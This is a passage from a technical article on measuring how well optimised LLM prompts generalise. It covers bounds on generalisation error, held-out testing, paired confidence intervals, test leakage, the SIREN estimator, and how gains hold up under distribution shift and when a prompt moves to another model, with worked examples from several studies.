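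Another experiment supports the claim that these prompts have limited room to overfit. When Akinwande and colleagues randomly changed some of the training labels, training accuracy fell along with test accuracy. The search could not find prompts that memorised the wrong labels. However, CLIP's prompts are short and only name a class. A page of instructions can contain worked examples, so it has more room to memorise.

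Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, try to get useful bounds on a prompt's error from 150 to 300 examples. They give the language model a description of the task before using it to calculate a prompt's probability, which makes sensible prompts more probable and the allowance smaller. Their search also minimises the bound instead of the training error. For hate speech detection with Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. Without the task description, the best bound was 88.2%.

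Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the 46.8% bound is too loose to be useful by itself. It may also be too low, because the formula they cite gives about 61% for the 160 examples they state, and 46.8% only for about 255. Favouring short, natural prompts may still reduce overfitting. The search that aimed only for accuracy found a longer prompt with a training error of 8.7% and a test error of 14.1%, while the short prompt did slightly better on test data than on training data. However, the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

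All these bounds assume that the examples are independent draws from the same population as the future data. The prior also must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. Madras and colleagues learned one of their priors from prompts that an earlier search on the same task had found, which is valid only if that search used separate examples or the bound accounts for the overlap. The bounds for CLIP also assume that the model didn't see the images during training, which Akinwande and colleagues could not check because CLIP's training data are not public.

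For most prompts that current optimisers produce, these bounds need too many examples to be practical. Suppose GEPA writes a 500-token prompt and a language model gives each token a probability of about one in seven. Then $\ln(1/P)$ is about 1,000, and reducing the allowance to 10 points takes about 50,000 examples. Soft prompts need even more. Lester and colleagues' five-token soft prompt has 20,480 numbers, and if each takes up 16 bits, the union bound needs over 11 million examples for the same allowance.

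A prompt's length no longer matters once the experimenter fixes the prompt and scores it on examples not used in the search. $N$ is then 1, and the 200 messages in the company's test set give an allowance of 8.7 points at 95% confidence. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the winner's curse as the gap between the winning score and performance on fresh data.

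## Checking the chosen prompt on held-out data

Scoring a fixed prompt on fresh examples removes the selection bias and takes little extra work. The prompt needs to be chosen before anyone sees the test results, because they could otherwise influence the choice.

### The steps in order

1. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets before running any search. Keep related examples together, so that all the messages about one faulty product, or all the questions about one article, go into the same set.
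2. Run the search several times with different seeds, using only the training and validation sets.
3. Choose one prompt from all the runs by its validation score. If several are too close to separate, take the shortest or the easiest to maintain.
4. Freeze the prompt and everything else that affects its score, including the model version, the temperature, the output limit and the program or judge that marks the answers.
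5. Run the chosen prompt and the starting prompt on the whole test set under the same conditions, and record the result for every item.
6. Report the difference between the two prompts with an interval, even if it is disappointing.

Step 1 keeps near-copies in the same set. Suppose forty customers complained about the same late delivery. A random split would put some of their messages in each set, and a prompt rule about that delivery would raise both the validation and test scores. Splitting by source prevents this, though it doesn't show how well the prompt would work on new kinds of data.

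In the complaints example, the engineer's chosen prompt scored 82 on the 100 validation messages, against 70 for the starting prompt. Suppose she now runs both on the 200 test messages and gets these counts:

| | Chosen prompt right | Chosen prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt right | 128 | 14 | 142 |
| Starting prompt wrong | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 71% to 78%. If $b$ messages go from wrong to right and $c$ go from right to wrong, out of $n$, the gain is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

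$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{42-\frac{14^2}{200}}\approx 0.032$$

The gain is therefore 7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 13.3. The validation gain had been 12.

Using the same messages for both prompts made this interval narrower. On two separate sets of 200 messages, the standard error would have been 4.3 points and the interval would have included zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, set out the general rule. If $X$ and $Y$ are the scores of two prompts on the same item, then

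$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

so pairing helps whenever the prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same items. It would hurt if they tended to succeed on opposite items, but some items are usually hard under any prompt.

The item-by-item record also shows changes that don't appear in the average. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, an optimised prompt for deciding whether a courtroom statement is hearsay got 36 of 49 test items right, one more than the starting prompt, because it fixed seven items and broke six. On IFBench, with the same task model, an optimised prompt fixed twelve of 42 items and broke two. A team whose other software relies on the old answers would have good reason to accept the second prompt and reject the first.

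### Two questions about quality

The engineer may want to know how good her chosen prompt is, or how good a prompt she would get by repeating the whole procedure. Let $\hat p(D,U)$ be the prompt that a procedure returns from development data $D$ (the training and validation sets) with random choices $U$. If $F^*$ is a prompt's true quality, the two quantities are

$$F^*(\hat p)\quad\text{for the prompt in hand, and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D,U}\big[F^*(\hat p(D,U))\big]\quad\text{for the procedure.}$$

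Testing the chosen prompt on fresh items is enough to estimate its quality, and the engineer needs no other evidence to ship it. Her prompt got 78% of 200 messages right, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 72% to 84%.

The quality of the procedure matters to someone who is choosing between optimisers or will rerun the search whenever the model changes. Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, treat it as what evaluation should measure. Estimating this quality requires several runs, ideally on redrawn development data, however large the test set is.

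The engineer also has to define what counts as one run of the procedure. If she normally searches once and ships the result, her five prompts are five observations, and their average test score estimates the score she can expect from one search. If she normally searches five times and keeps the prompt that scores best on validation data, the five searches together are one observation. She can still score the other four prompts on the test set once she has recorded her choice.

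### Test sets that are too small

Suppose two prompts truly differ by 8 points and give different results on 20% of items. On 24 items, the better prompt scores higher about 75% of the time, ties about 13% of the time, and scores lower about 13% of the time. On 120 items, it scores higher 97% of the time. Even then, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±8 points, so roughly half of such tests would not rule out a difference of zero.

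Liu and colleagues measured this uncertainty when comparing optimisers. With 150 to 200 test examples per task, the median standard error of a paired difference was 2.1 points, which gives an interval of about plus or minus 4 points. They enlarged four test sets to between 731 and 1,000 examples and rescored the same prompts, which lowered the standard error to 1.0. Their own optimiser, BudgetAPO, kept its rank on all four tasks, but its largest lead shrank from 11.6 points to 9.9.

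Scores from the search itself are usually even noisier. BudgetAPO bases all its decisions in a run on one fixed sample of 10 to 30 validation examples. For each of 35 combinations of task model and benchmark, Liu and colleagues took 9 to 13 prompts from one search and scored them on 40 test examples. The median rank correlation between the search and test rankings was only 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was positive in 21 of the 34 combinations for which it could be calculated.

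Search and test scores can correlate weakly even when some prompts are better than others. If the prompts' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 4 points, and any two prompts gave different results on 20% of examples, scores on 15 search examples and 40 test examples would correlate at only about 0.27. Most of the prompts compared were also the search's top scorers, which lowers the correlation further. The selected prompts still beat the average of the prompts tested by a median of 1.7 points, and the starting prompt by a median of 2.4. A search score from one or two dozen examples can therefore help find a slightly better prompt even if it is nearly useless for ranking the candidates.

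In one run, the proposer generated the same prompt twice, word for word. The first copy scored 76.6% and the second 82.0% on the same ten examples, a difference due to noise from sampling the task model's answers. BudgetAPO accepted the second copy as an improvement on the first.

### Test sets that leak or wear out

Leaked test items can distort a test score far more than a small sample can. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* demonstrates this with an early version of its optimiser on the hearsay task. The starting prompt got 44 of 64 test items right (68.8%). An optimised prompt got 47 right (73.4%) when the optimiser did not see the test items, and 61 (95.3%) when it received them as feedback. Each result comes from a single run, but the contrast is too large to be explained by noise. The 95.3% score is also almost no evidence of how the leaked prompt would perform on new cases, where it could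 do better or worse than the prompt optimised without the test items.

Test data can easily leak into the optimisation by accident, for example when someone pastes test failures into the proposer's instructions or picks among five runs by their test scores. One simple check is to search the final prompt for passages copied from the data. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* looked for shared sequences of eight words and found none in 16 of its 19 final prompts. The other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false answers. This kind of search misses paraphrases, so it can't rule out leakage.

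Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable, even if the engineer only looks at the total score. Suppose she tries ten versions of her prompt on the 200 test messages and keeps the highest-scoring one. If all ten are equally good and any two give different results on 20% of messages, the winner's score will be about 3.4 percentage points too high on average. If she also reads the errors and writes rules to fix them, she is using the test messages as training data.

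*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) reports a result of this kind with suitable caution. Three copies of one model, prompted to act as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, debate whether evidence supports a claim. A GEPA-style search rewrote their prompts, and Ji compared seven rewrites with the original on 120 held-out items. The best rewrite gained 5.83 points, or seven items, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for testing seven rewrites. Under the same 20% assumption, the best of seven rewrites no better than the original would gain 3.9 points on average by chance. A replication found a gain of 5.00 points, which is stronger evidence to the extent that it used items that had not helped to pick the rewrite.

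The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With seven comparisons, each interval extends 2.69 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. This works only if the experimenter counts every comparison, including those that produced no useful result. A company that receives new messages every day will often find it easier to label another 200 than to work out how many comparisons it has made on the old ones.

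### A research agent tested on 500 new tasks

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, followed most of these steps and published enough detail to show what happens to a validation gain on held-out data. Their agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. They used GEPA to optimise its two prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans the work and one for a researcher that searches. GPT-5.4 was the task model and GPT-5.5 was the proposer.

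The score of each report runs from 0 to 1:

$$R=g\,(w_1\,\text{link}+w_2\,\text{relevance}+w_3\,\text{support}+w_4\,\text{numbering})$$

Here $g$ depends on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer scores zero however good its citations are. The other terms measure whether the cited pages exist in the collection, are relevant to the claim and support it, and whether the references are properly numbered. Smaller models judge relevance and support.

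Lumer and colleagues grouped the tasks by source article before dividing them, so no topic appeared in more than one set. The training set had 24 tasks on 12 topics, the validation set had 24 tasks on 12 topics, and the test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics. GEPA could run the agent up to 240 times and produced six new candidate prompts.

The best candidate raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test set, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107. The new prompts did better on 287 tasks and worse on 147. The interval assumes the 500 tasks are independent, although about two come from each topic. If scores for tasks on the same topic always changed together, the interval would widen to roughly 0.04 to 0.12, which still excludes zero.

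The validation gain was 2.6 times the test gain. The two gains differ by 0.123 because the winning prompts scored 0.093 higher on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, while the starting prompts scored 0.030 lower. Selection can explain the winning prompts' higher validation scores but not the starting prompts' lower ones, since nobody chose the starting prompts for their score. The validation set was also too small to measure the gain precisely. On the test set, the change in each task's score had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks, so the average change over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065.

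Two more runs with different seeds gave the following results, each on the 500 test tasks:

| Seed | Validation gain | Test gain | 95% interval for test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.051 to 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.104 to 0.156 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.086 to 0.140 |

All three pairs of prompts clearly beat the starting pair, but the result of a fourth run is much less certain. The mean test gain is 0.107, with a standard deviation of 0.026 between runs, so the 95% interval for the mean gain is about 0.04 to 0.17. The interval for a single new run is about −0.02 to 0.24.

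#### The answer key that earned nothing

Nearly half the text of the winning prompts, by word count, was a list of training questions with their answers and sources, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". The list appeared in the first edit that GEPA accepted and grew after that. The validation tasks covered other topics, so the list is unlikely to explain the inflated validation score.

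Lumer and colleagues tested whether the list helped even on the questions it contained. On the 24 training questions, the new prompts gained 0.090, about the same as on the test set, and the score for correct answers stayed at 0.92. On 96 new questions about the same articles, the prompts gained 0.071 for articles whose answers were in the list and 0.154 for the other articles.

The average gain on 24 questions is weak evidence, because its standard error is again about 0.065. The unchanged score for correct answers is more informative. The agent could already find nearly all the answers by searching, so a list of them added little. On a task where the model often doesn't know the answer, the same kind of list could greatly raise the score on the questions it covers without helping on new ones.

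A deletion test supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle it. Lumer and colleagues removed the memorised material from the prompts, leaving general rules such as putting the answer first and giving each claim its own citation. On 100 test tasks, the starting prompts scored 0.684, the shortened ones 0.731 and the full ones 0.767. They say a practitioner could have written the shortened version by hand, but that is a guess, since GEPA wrote the rules. The difference between the shortened and full prompts has an interval from −0.021 to 0.096, so the deleted material could have contributed nothing or a good part of the gain.

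#### What the proposer was told

In the main experiment, the proposer received written feedback on each part of the score, for example that a cited page did not support the claim. Another experiment replaced this feedback with a single number. With two seeds per setting and 120 test tasks, the average test gain was 0.075 with written feedback and −0.021 with the single number.

Lumer and colleagues call detailed feedback "the causal ingredient", but four runs are too few to establish that. At least one of the two runs with single-number feedback found no improvement. If that run counts as zero, which fits the reported mean and spread, the other lost about 0.04, only slightly more than the standard error of about 0.03 for 120 tasks. Both runs with detailed feedback did better than both runs without it, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The mechanism is plausible, because a proposer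 given only a number has no description of what went wrong. Averaging three scores per answer did not raise the test gain (0.059), though that comparison also has only two seeds.

Fresh tasks don't protect against a faulty judge, because the same judge marks both the validation and the test answers. The task model, the proposer and the judges in this study all came from OpenAI. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 12 test tasks, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. It is reassuring that a judge from another company also found a gain, but 12 tasks are too few to say much about its size.

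### SIREN and the question of what it estimates

Scoring one frozen prompt uses the test set for a single purpose. SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, tries to get more from the same data by using every item for both selection and scoring, but never for both at once. It works as follows:

1. Run the search, then freeze a shortlist of $K$ prompts.
2. Take a pool of items that the search did not use and score every prompt on every item.
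3. Divide the pool at random into two halves. Let $S_k$ be the average score of prompt $k$ on the first half and $T_k$ its average on the second.
4. Give each prompt a weight $q_k$ proportional to $e^{S_k/\tau}$, with the weights adding up to 1. This is the softmax function, the same formula that gives a model's token probabilities at temperature $\tau$.
5. Use these weights to average the second-half scores, giving $\sum_k q_k T_k$.
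6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for ten random divisions and average the results.
7. Calculate an interval by giving the items random weights 2,000 times. This calculation includes both ways in which an item affects the result, through the second-half scores and through the choice of weights.

Step 7 does not rerun the search, so the interval covers uncertainty about the items but not about what another search would find.

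Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used eleven open-weight models, two kinds of search and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations across the two subjects. They mainly compared SIREN with the usual practice of reporting the highest score in the pool, which overshot their reference value by 1.85 points on average. SIREN's average absolute error was 0.24. On whether the search had beaten the default prompt, the highest score agreed with the reference in 109 of the 176 cases, and SIREN agreed in 167.

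SIREN's apparent advantage in these figures depends on the reference value, which is a weighted average of the shortlisted prompts' accuracies. The temperature $\tau$ was 1 and accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the weights are nearly equal. A prompt with an accuracy of 0.40 gets only $e^{0.1}$, or 1.11, times the weight of one with 0.30. Suppose nine prompts have a true accuracy of 30% and the tenth has 40%. The best prompt then gets 10.9% of the weight instead of 10%, and SIREN reports about 31.1%, close to the plain average of 31%. Someone who deploys the best prompt will get 40%, but reporting 40% would count as a bias of 8.9 points.

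The reference value also comes from SIREN's own rule, applied to the same table of scores, so its close agreement with SIREN's result is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues calculated it from 100,000 random divisions of the table, whereas SIREN uses ten.

They also tested a method that picks the single best prompt on one half of the pool and scores it on the other half, averaged over ten divisions. Luck in choosing the prompt can't inflate that score, so their results let us roughly separate luck from the difference in target. The table gives each method's average difference from the reference, in percentage points.

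| Questions and search | Highest score in the pool | Best on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
| Average | +1.85 | +1.04 | −0.05 |

On average, a little over half of the supposed bias remains even when selection and scoring use different questions. That part mostly reflects a difference in what is being estimated, since the best prompt on the shortlist really is better than the average one. The other 0.8 points or so are closer to a true selection bias but still slightly overestimate it, because a prompt picked on the whole pool tends to be a little better than one picked on half of it.

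Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in targets and, in an appendix, compare each method with its own target. Reporting the highest score has an average error of 0.22 points and SIREN has 0.24, and both get the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. This comparison probably makes reporting the highest score look more accurate than it is. They redraw the questions many times, pick a winner each time, and treat that winner's accuracy in the original table as its true accuracy. A prompt that was lucky on the original questions therefore counts as good, so the comparison leaves out most of the winner's curse.

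The clearest evidence for SIREN comes from a simulation in which all prompts are equally good, so the average and the best have the same true accuracy. With 50 prompts and 500 items, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time. SIREN's interval contained it 94% of the time. The method removes selection bias, but at the temperature used in the main experiments it estimates a quantity that few people who optimise prompts want to know.

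A lower temperature would bring SIREN closer to answering the usual question. At $\tau=0.02$, a prompt that leads another by 10 points gets 148 times the weight. But the theory behind the interval requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores. In another simulation with nearly tied prompts, coverage fell to 89.8% for intervals based on picking a single winner but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with softmax weights. Someone who plans to ship one prompt can avoid the problem by choosing it on one part of the data and scoring it on the rest.

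### Dividing a small data set

When labelled examples are few, it makes sense to choose the test set size first, because it determines how small a gain the experimenter can detect. The table shows roughly how far a 95% interval extends on either side of the measured gain.

| Test items | Prompts give different results on 10% of items | On 20% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 8.8 points | ± 12.4 points |
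| 100 | ± 6.2 | ± 8.8 |
| 200 | ± 4.4 | ± 6.2 |
| 500 | ± 2.8 | ± 3.9 |
| 1,000 | ± 2.0 | ± 2.8 |

The engineer's division of the 400 examples into 100, 100 and 200 is reasonable. The training set can often be smaller than people expect, because an optimiser like GEPA reads only a few examples at a time. Lumer and colleagues got a real improvement from 24 training and 24 validation tasks, although the validation score was a poor estimate of the size of that improvement.

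If there isn't enough data for three sets, it is better to merge the training and validation sets than to give up the test set. The validation score will then overestimate performance even more, but the test score is the one reported. BudgetAPO uses the same few examples for feedback and selection. With 250 model calls per search, it had the highest average test score of six optimisers on all five task models. Liu and colleagues designed both the optimiser and the comparison, so the ranking needs independent confirmation, but the result shows that a separate validation set isn't essential.

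The validation set also has to fit the search budget. GEPA's first pass over that set could take 300 calls in this comparison. With a limit of 250 calls, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its 105 runs.

With fewer than about 150 examples, any single test set is too small to be very useful. Nested cross-validation lets every example serve as a test item once. The experimenter divides the data into five parts, still keeping related examples together. She runs the entire search, including the choice of a winning prompt, on four parts and scores that prompt on the fifth. She repeats this with each part as the test set and averages the five scores.

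This takes at least five searches and produces five different prompts, so it measures the procedure rather than any one prompt. If she then runs a final search on all the data, the average score only estimates how good the resulting prompt will be. The estimate may be slightly low, since each of the five searches had a fifth less data. Zhang and colleagues did this on law questions with four seeds for each part, for a total of 20 searches, and the winning prompts averaged 32.4%.

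The engineer can have fewer messages labelled if she has plenty of unlabelled ones. Messages that both prompts label the same way add nothing to the difference in accuracy, so she doesn't need their true labels. She can run both frozen prompts on 1,000 new messages and have staff label only those on which the prompts disagree, without telling them which prompt gave which answer. If the prompts disagree on 21% of messages, as they did on her test set, staff would label 210. The standard error of the gain would be about 1.4 points, compared with 3.2 from labelling 200 messages at random. This method measures only the gain, so she still needs a labelled random sample to find out how accurate either prompt is.

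## Testing the prompt on shifted data and other models

The engineer's chosen prompt beat the starting prompt by 7 points on 200 test messages, but those messages came from the same batch as the data used to search for the prompt. Next year's complaints may concern a new product, arrive in Portuguese or go to a newer model. Statisticians call a change in the kind of data a distribution shift, and a test on data from the old source can't show how well a prompt will work after such a shift. She needs further tests on harder or related tasks, on data from other groups or in other languages, and on other task models or later versions of her current one.

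### Comparing gains instead of scores

Every prompt tends to score lower on harder data, so a fall in the chosen prompt's score says little by itself. The useful quantity is its gain over the starting prompt. Let $F_S$ be accuracy on the source test and $F_T$ accuracy on the shifted test, with $p_0$ the starting prompt and $p^*$ the chosen one. The two gains are

$$G_S=F_S(p^*)-F_S(p_0),\qquad G_T=F_T(p^*)-F_T(p_0)$$

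Suppose the engineer collects 200 messages about a new product. On these, the chosen prompt's accuracy falls from 78% to 64% and the starting prompt's from 71% to 60%, so the gain shrinks from 7 points to 4. Each gain has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the loss of 3 points has a standard error of 4.5 and an interval from −6 to 12. She has no good evidence that the shift reduced her prompt's advantage over the starting prompt. With 1,000 messages in each test, the interval would be about plus or minus 4 points.

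The gain on the source data has to be measured on the test set. Her validation gain was 12 points, and comparing that with the 4-point gain on the shifted data would count the loss from selection bias as an effect of the shift.

| Test | Hold fixed | Report | What can look like a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder or related task | Both prompts, model version, output limit, scoring | Gain on each task and the difference, with an interval | Harder questions lower all scores; longer answers hit the output limit |
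| Other groups or languages | The same, plus items per group and the mix of correct labels | Gain for each group named in advance, with false alarms and misses | Small groups give noisy gains, and the lowest of several is low partly by chance |
| Other model or later version | Both prompts, all test items, scoring | Gain on each model and the difference on the same items | Selection inflated the gain on the first model |

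### Harder tasks and narrow rules

Instruction optimisers tend to make prompts longer. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TextReg* that the added rules also apply to fewer and fewer inputs. In a counting task, listing the items one by one before giving the total would be a broad rule, while counting tomatoes as vegetables would be a narrow one that presumably helps with few inputs beyond one training example.

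They define the gap between source and target data as

$$\Delta(p;T)=L_T(p)-L_S(p)$$

where $L_S$ is the average loss on the training data and $L_T$ the average loss on the target data. A prompt overfits, in their sense, when the search lowers $L_S$ but raises $\Delta$. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, the growth in $\Delta$ during a search is simply the training gain minus the target gain. A prompt that gains 10 points on the training data and 5 on the target therefore counts as overfitted, even though it helped on both. The training gain also includes selection bias, so the gap can grow without any shift at all. Fu and colleagues avoid these problems in their experiments by reporting accuracy on the target.

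Their method, TextReg, is a regulariser, meaning something that discourages needless complexity during a search. It aims to keep down the product

$$\text{length in tokens}\times(1-\text{average scope of the rules})$$

where a rule's scope is the average degree to which it is relevant to an input. Nobody can measure scope exactly, so TextReg never calculates the product. Instead, a language model reads each piece of feedback and drops corrections that concern only one example or only style. It also consults a running list of earlier rules, and a rule that keeps coming up is more likely to stay. After each rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt grew by more than 20%, and the language model judges whether the new rules are narrower. If either has happened, the next rewrite comes with a request to merge or generalise rules. A correction that the task really needs takes priority over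 this request.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on two kinds of puzzle with three objects, then tested them on versions with five and seven. The model has to work out the order of the objects from clues in one kind, and where an object ends up after several swaps in the other. They also optimised prompts on school arithmetic and tested them on two other arithmetic collections, SVAMP and MultiArith. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four task models and, for the optimisers, also over four runs.

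| Target task | Fixed "think step by step" prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, equal budget | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | – | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | – | 95.7 |

Ordinary optimisation with TextGrad hurt on the harder ordering puzzles and helped on the harder swaps. TextReg did better than TextGrad on all six targets, but it also made about twice as many calls to the proposer model. When TextGrad got the same number of calls, about two thirds of TextReg's lead on the puzzles disappeared, leaving an average of 2.3 points. The paper reports no spread between the four runs, so it is hard to say how secure that remainder is. (Extra calls made a third optimiser,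 REVOLVE, worse on the swaps by 4 to 6 points, which suggests that the spread may not be small.)

The experiment changes both the task and the model, since the searches used Qwen2.5 7B and the tests used four other models. Nearly all of TextGrad's loss on arithmetic came from one of these, Phi-3.5 Mini. On seven-object swaps with Llama 3 8B, TextReg led TextGrad by 10.3 points when the search had used Qwen, but by only 3.2 when the search had used Llama. Some of the overfitting that the regulariser prevents may therefore be to the search model rather than to easy puzzles.

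The evidence on prompt length is clearer. On the seven-object puzzles with two of the models, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens while accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens and 47.0% accuracy. REVOLVE's were shorter, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%, so length alone doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. On the source test of new three-object swap puzzles, TextGrad's prompts scored 89.8% and TextReg's 86.0%, so a team that looked only at that test would have picked TextGrad's.

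In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles, then tested the models on a related but different kind of task, playing up to ten moves against a strong chess program. The puzzle gains brought no significant improvement in average move quality for the three models tested this way. This is weak evidence against transfer, because for two of the models the average varied so much between repeats that a large improvement could have gone unnoticed.

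### New domains, groups and languages

Soft prompts seem to lose more performance than hard prompts when the data source changes, at least in older models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Concentrate Attention*, used RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, to classify reviews from three datasets. Soft prompts averaged 74.6% when trained on the same dataset as the test, and 65.1% when trained on the other two. Two related methods, which add learned vectors at every layer of the model, lost 7.0 and 7.6 points. A method that picks a ready-made hard prompt for each input lost only 2.2. The test data are the same in both conditions, so harder test data can't explain these losses. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that soft prompts overfit the source because only the training objective guides them, whereas real words already have meaning for the model.

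The same study also covers tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the soft prompts scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on these tasks, even on the dataset they were trained on, so their accuracy could not fall much on other data.

Soft prompts for a recent model can help outside their training domains. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trains soft prompts to imitate specialised versions of a model, then combines four of these prompts. The combination raised the score on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems outside the four training domains, from 11.1% to 25.8%. Merging the specialised models' weights did about as well, at 25.6%. These soft prompts were trained on other models' behaviour instead of a few labelled reviews, which may matter more than the age of the model.

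Marchenko and Somov partly tested whether optimised prompts work on groups within a data set that were left out of the training examples. In their MultiNLI experiment, the training examples covered only some genres of text and excluded the one with the lowest initial accuracy, articles from Verbatim, a magazine about language. Two optimised prompts still gained 3.2 and 3.8 points on that genre. However, the validation data included Verbatim articles, so they could still influence the searches. On CivilComments, which was set up the same way, none of the 25 optimised prompts significantly improved results for the group that started out worst.

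A gain for one group can also come from a change in strictness. A prompt that makes the model label more comments toxic will catch more toxic comments in Amharic but also raise more false alarms. Marchenko and Somov compared their GEPA prompts with one-line edits to strictness. One GEPA prompt scored 5.1 points higher on Amharic than the best of these edits, and its false-alarm rate was within the range the edits produced, so it did more than make the model stricter.

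Some searches are designed to find prompts that hold up under a shift. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) looks for the prompt with the best worst-case score over a set of distributions close to the source, and reports a gain of about 25 points on automatic debugging under a shift. These distributions mostly contain the same kinds of example in different proportions, so the method should help if refund complaints become more common, but it offers little protection against a language that never appeared in the data.

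### Four gains that did not survive a change of model

Marchenko and Somov found four prompts with significant gains on the initially worst group, using Gemma 3 12B as the task model. They then ran these prompts unchanged on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. With the starting prompt, both models were about as accurate as Gemma, and largely the same groups were hard for them. The table gives the gain over the starting prompt in points, with 95% intervals. Asterisks mark results that remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

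| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, seed 43, Amharic | 6.1 (2.3 to 10.1)* | −3.4 (−7.2 to 0.2) | −2.0 (−6.0 to 1.6) |
| GEPA, seed 42, Amharic | 5.5 (1.9 to 9.5)* | −0.2 (−3.2 to 3.0) | −4.2 (−7.9 to −0.6) |
| APE, seed 43, Verbatim articles | 3.2 (1.2 to 5.2)* | −3.4 (−5.4 to −1.6)* | −3.4 (−6.2 to −0.8)* |
| GEPA, seed 42, Verbatim articles | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.2)* | −2.4 (−4.4 to −0.6)* | 0.0 (−2.0 to 2.0) |

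None of the gains on Gemma carried over to either of the other two models, and two of the prompts produced three significant losses in total. On the examples that all three models answered, the gain on Gemma was 3.8 to 9.8 points larger than the effect on the other two, and all eight differences were significant.

Marchenko and Somov argue that selection can't explain the losses because it inflates only the gain on Gemma. If the prompt were useless on every model, its measured effect on another model would be near zero and only rarely a significant loss. The prompts weren't chosen for doing badly on GPT-4o mini, so that measurement isn't biased downward.

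Selection alone can turn an apparent gain into a loss if most edits do harm, as Hu and Tang found in their searches. Selected scores fall back towards the average quality of the candidates, which is then below zero. The reversal here is too large for that explanation. The APE prompt's gain on Gemma has a standard error of about 1 point. If the prompt's true effect were −3.4 points on both models, luck would have raised its Gemma score by 6.6 standard errors, whereas the best of 22 equally good prompts leads their average by about 1.9 standard errors.

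The eight differences between models are weaker evidence than the losses, because each includes the inflated gain on Gemma. Selection could account for roughly 2 points of each difference on Verbatim articles and roughly 3 points of each on Amharic. That would be more than half of the smallest difference (3.8 points) but less than half of the largest (9.8 points).

A further comparison uses all 25 optimised prompts on CivilComments, so it doesn't depend on selecting the best ones. Marchenko and Somov measured how much each prompt changed accuracy on whichever class, toxic or non-toxic, the model handled worse. The correlation between the changes on Gemma and on GPT-4o mini was only 0.28. The measurements were precise enough to allow a correlation of 0.97, so the low figure reflects a real difference in how the prompts affected the two models.

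These are yes-or-no tasks with answers of at most 16 tokens, where a prompt can help by correcting a model's tendency to say "yes" too often. Another model may say "no" too often. Prompts may carry over better to other models on tasks that need more explanation.

### Prompts that do transfer

The best evidence for transfer comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who optimised prompts with GEPA on Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and ran them on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average gain over six benchmarks was 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 (5.6) or TextGrad (6.1) achieved by searching on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. On the Wikipedia questions, the transferred prompts gained 27.7 points, nearly as much as the 31 that GEPA gained by searching on that model. The advice to search for what the first documents lack describes the task, so another model can plausibly use it too.

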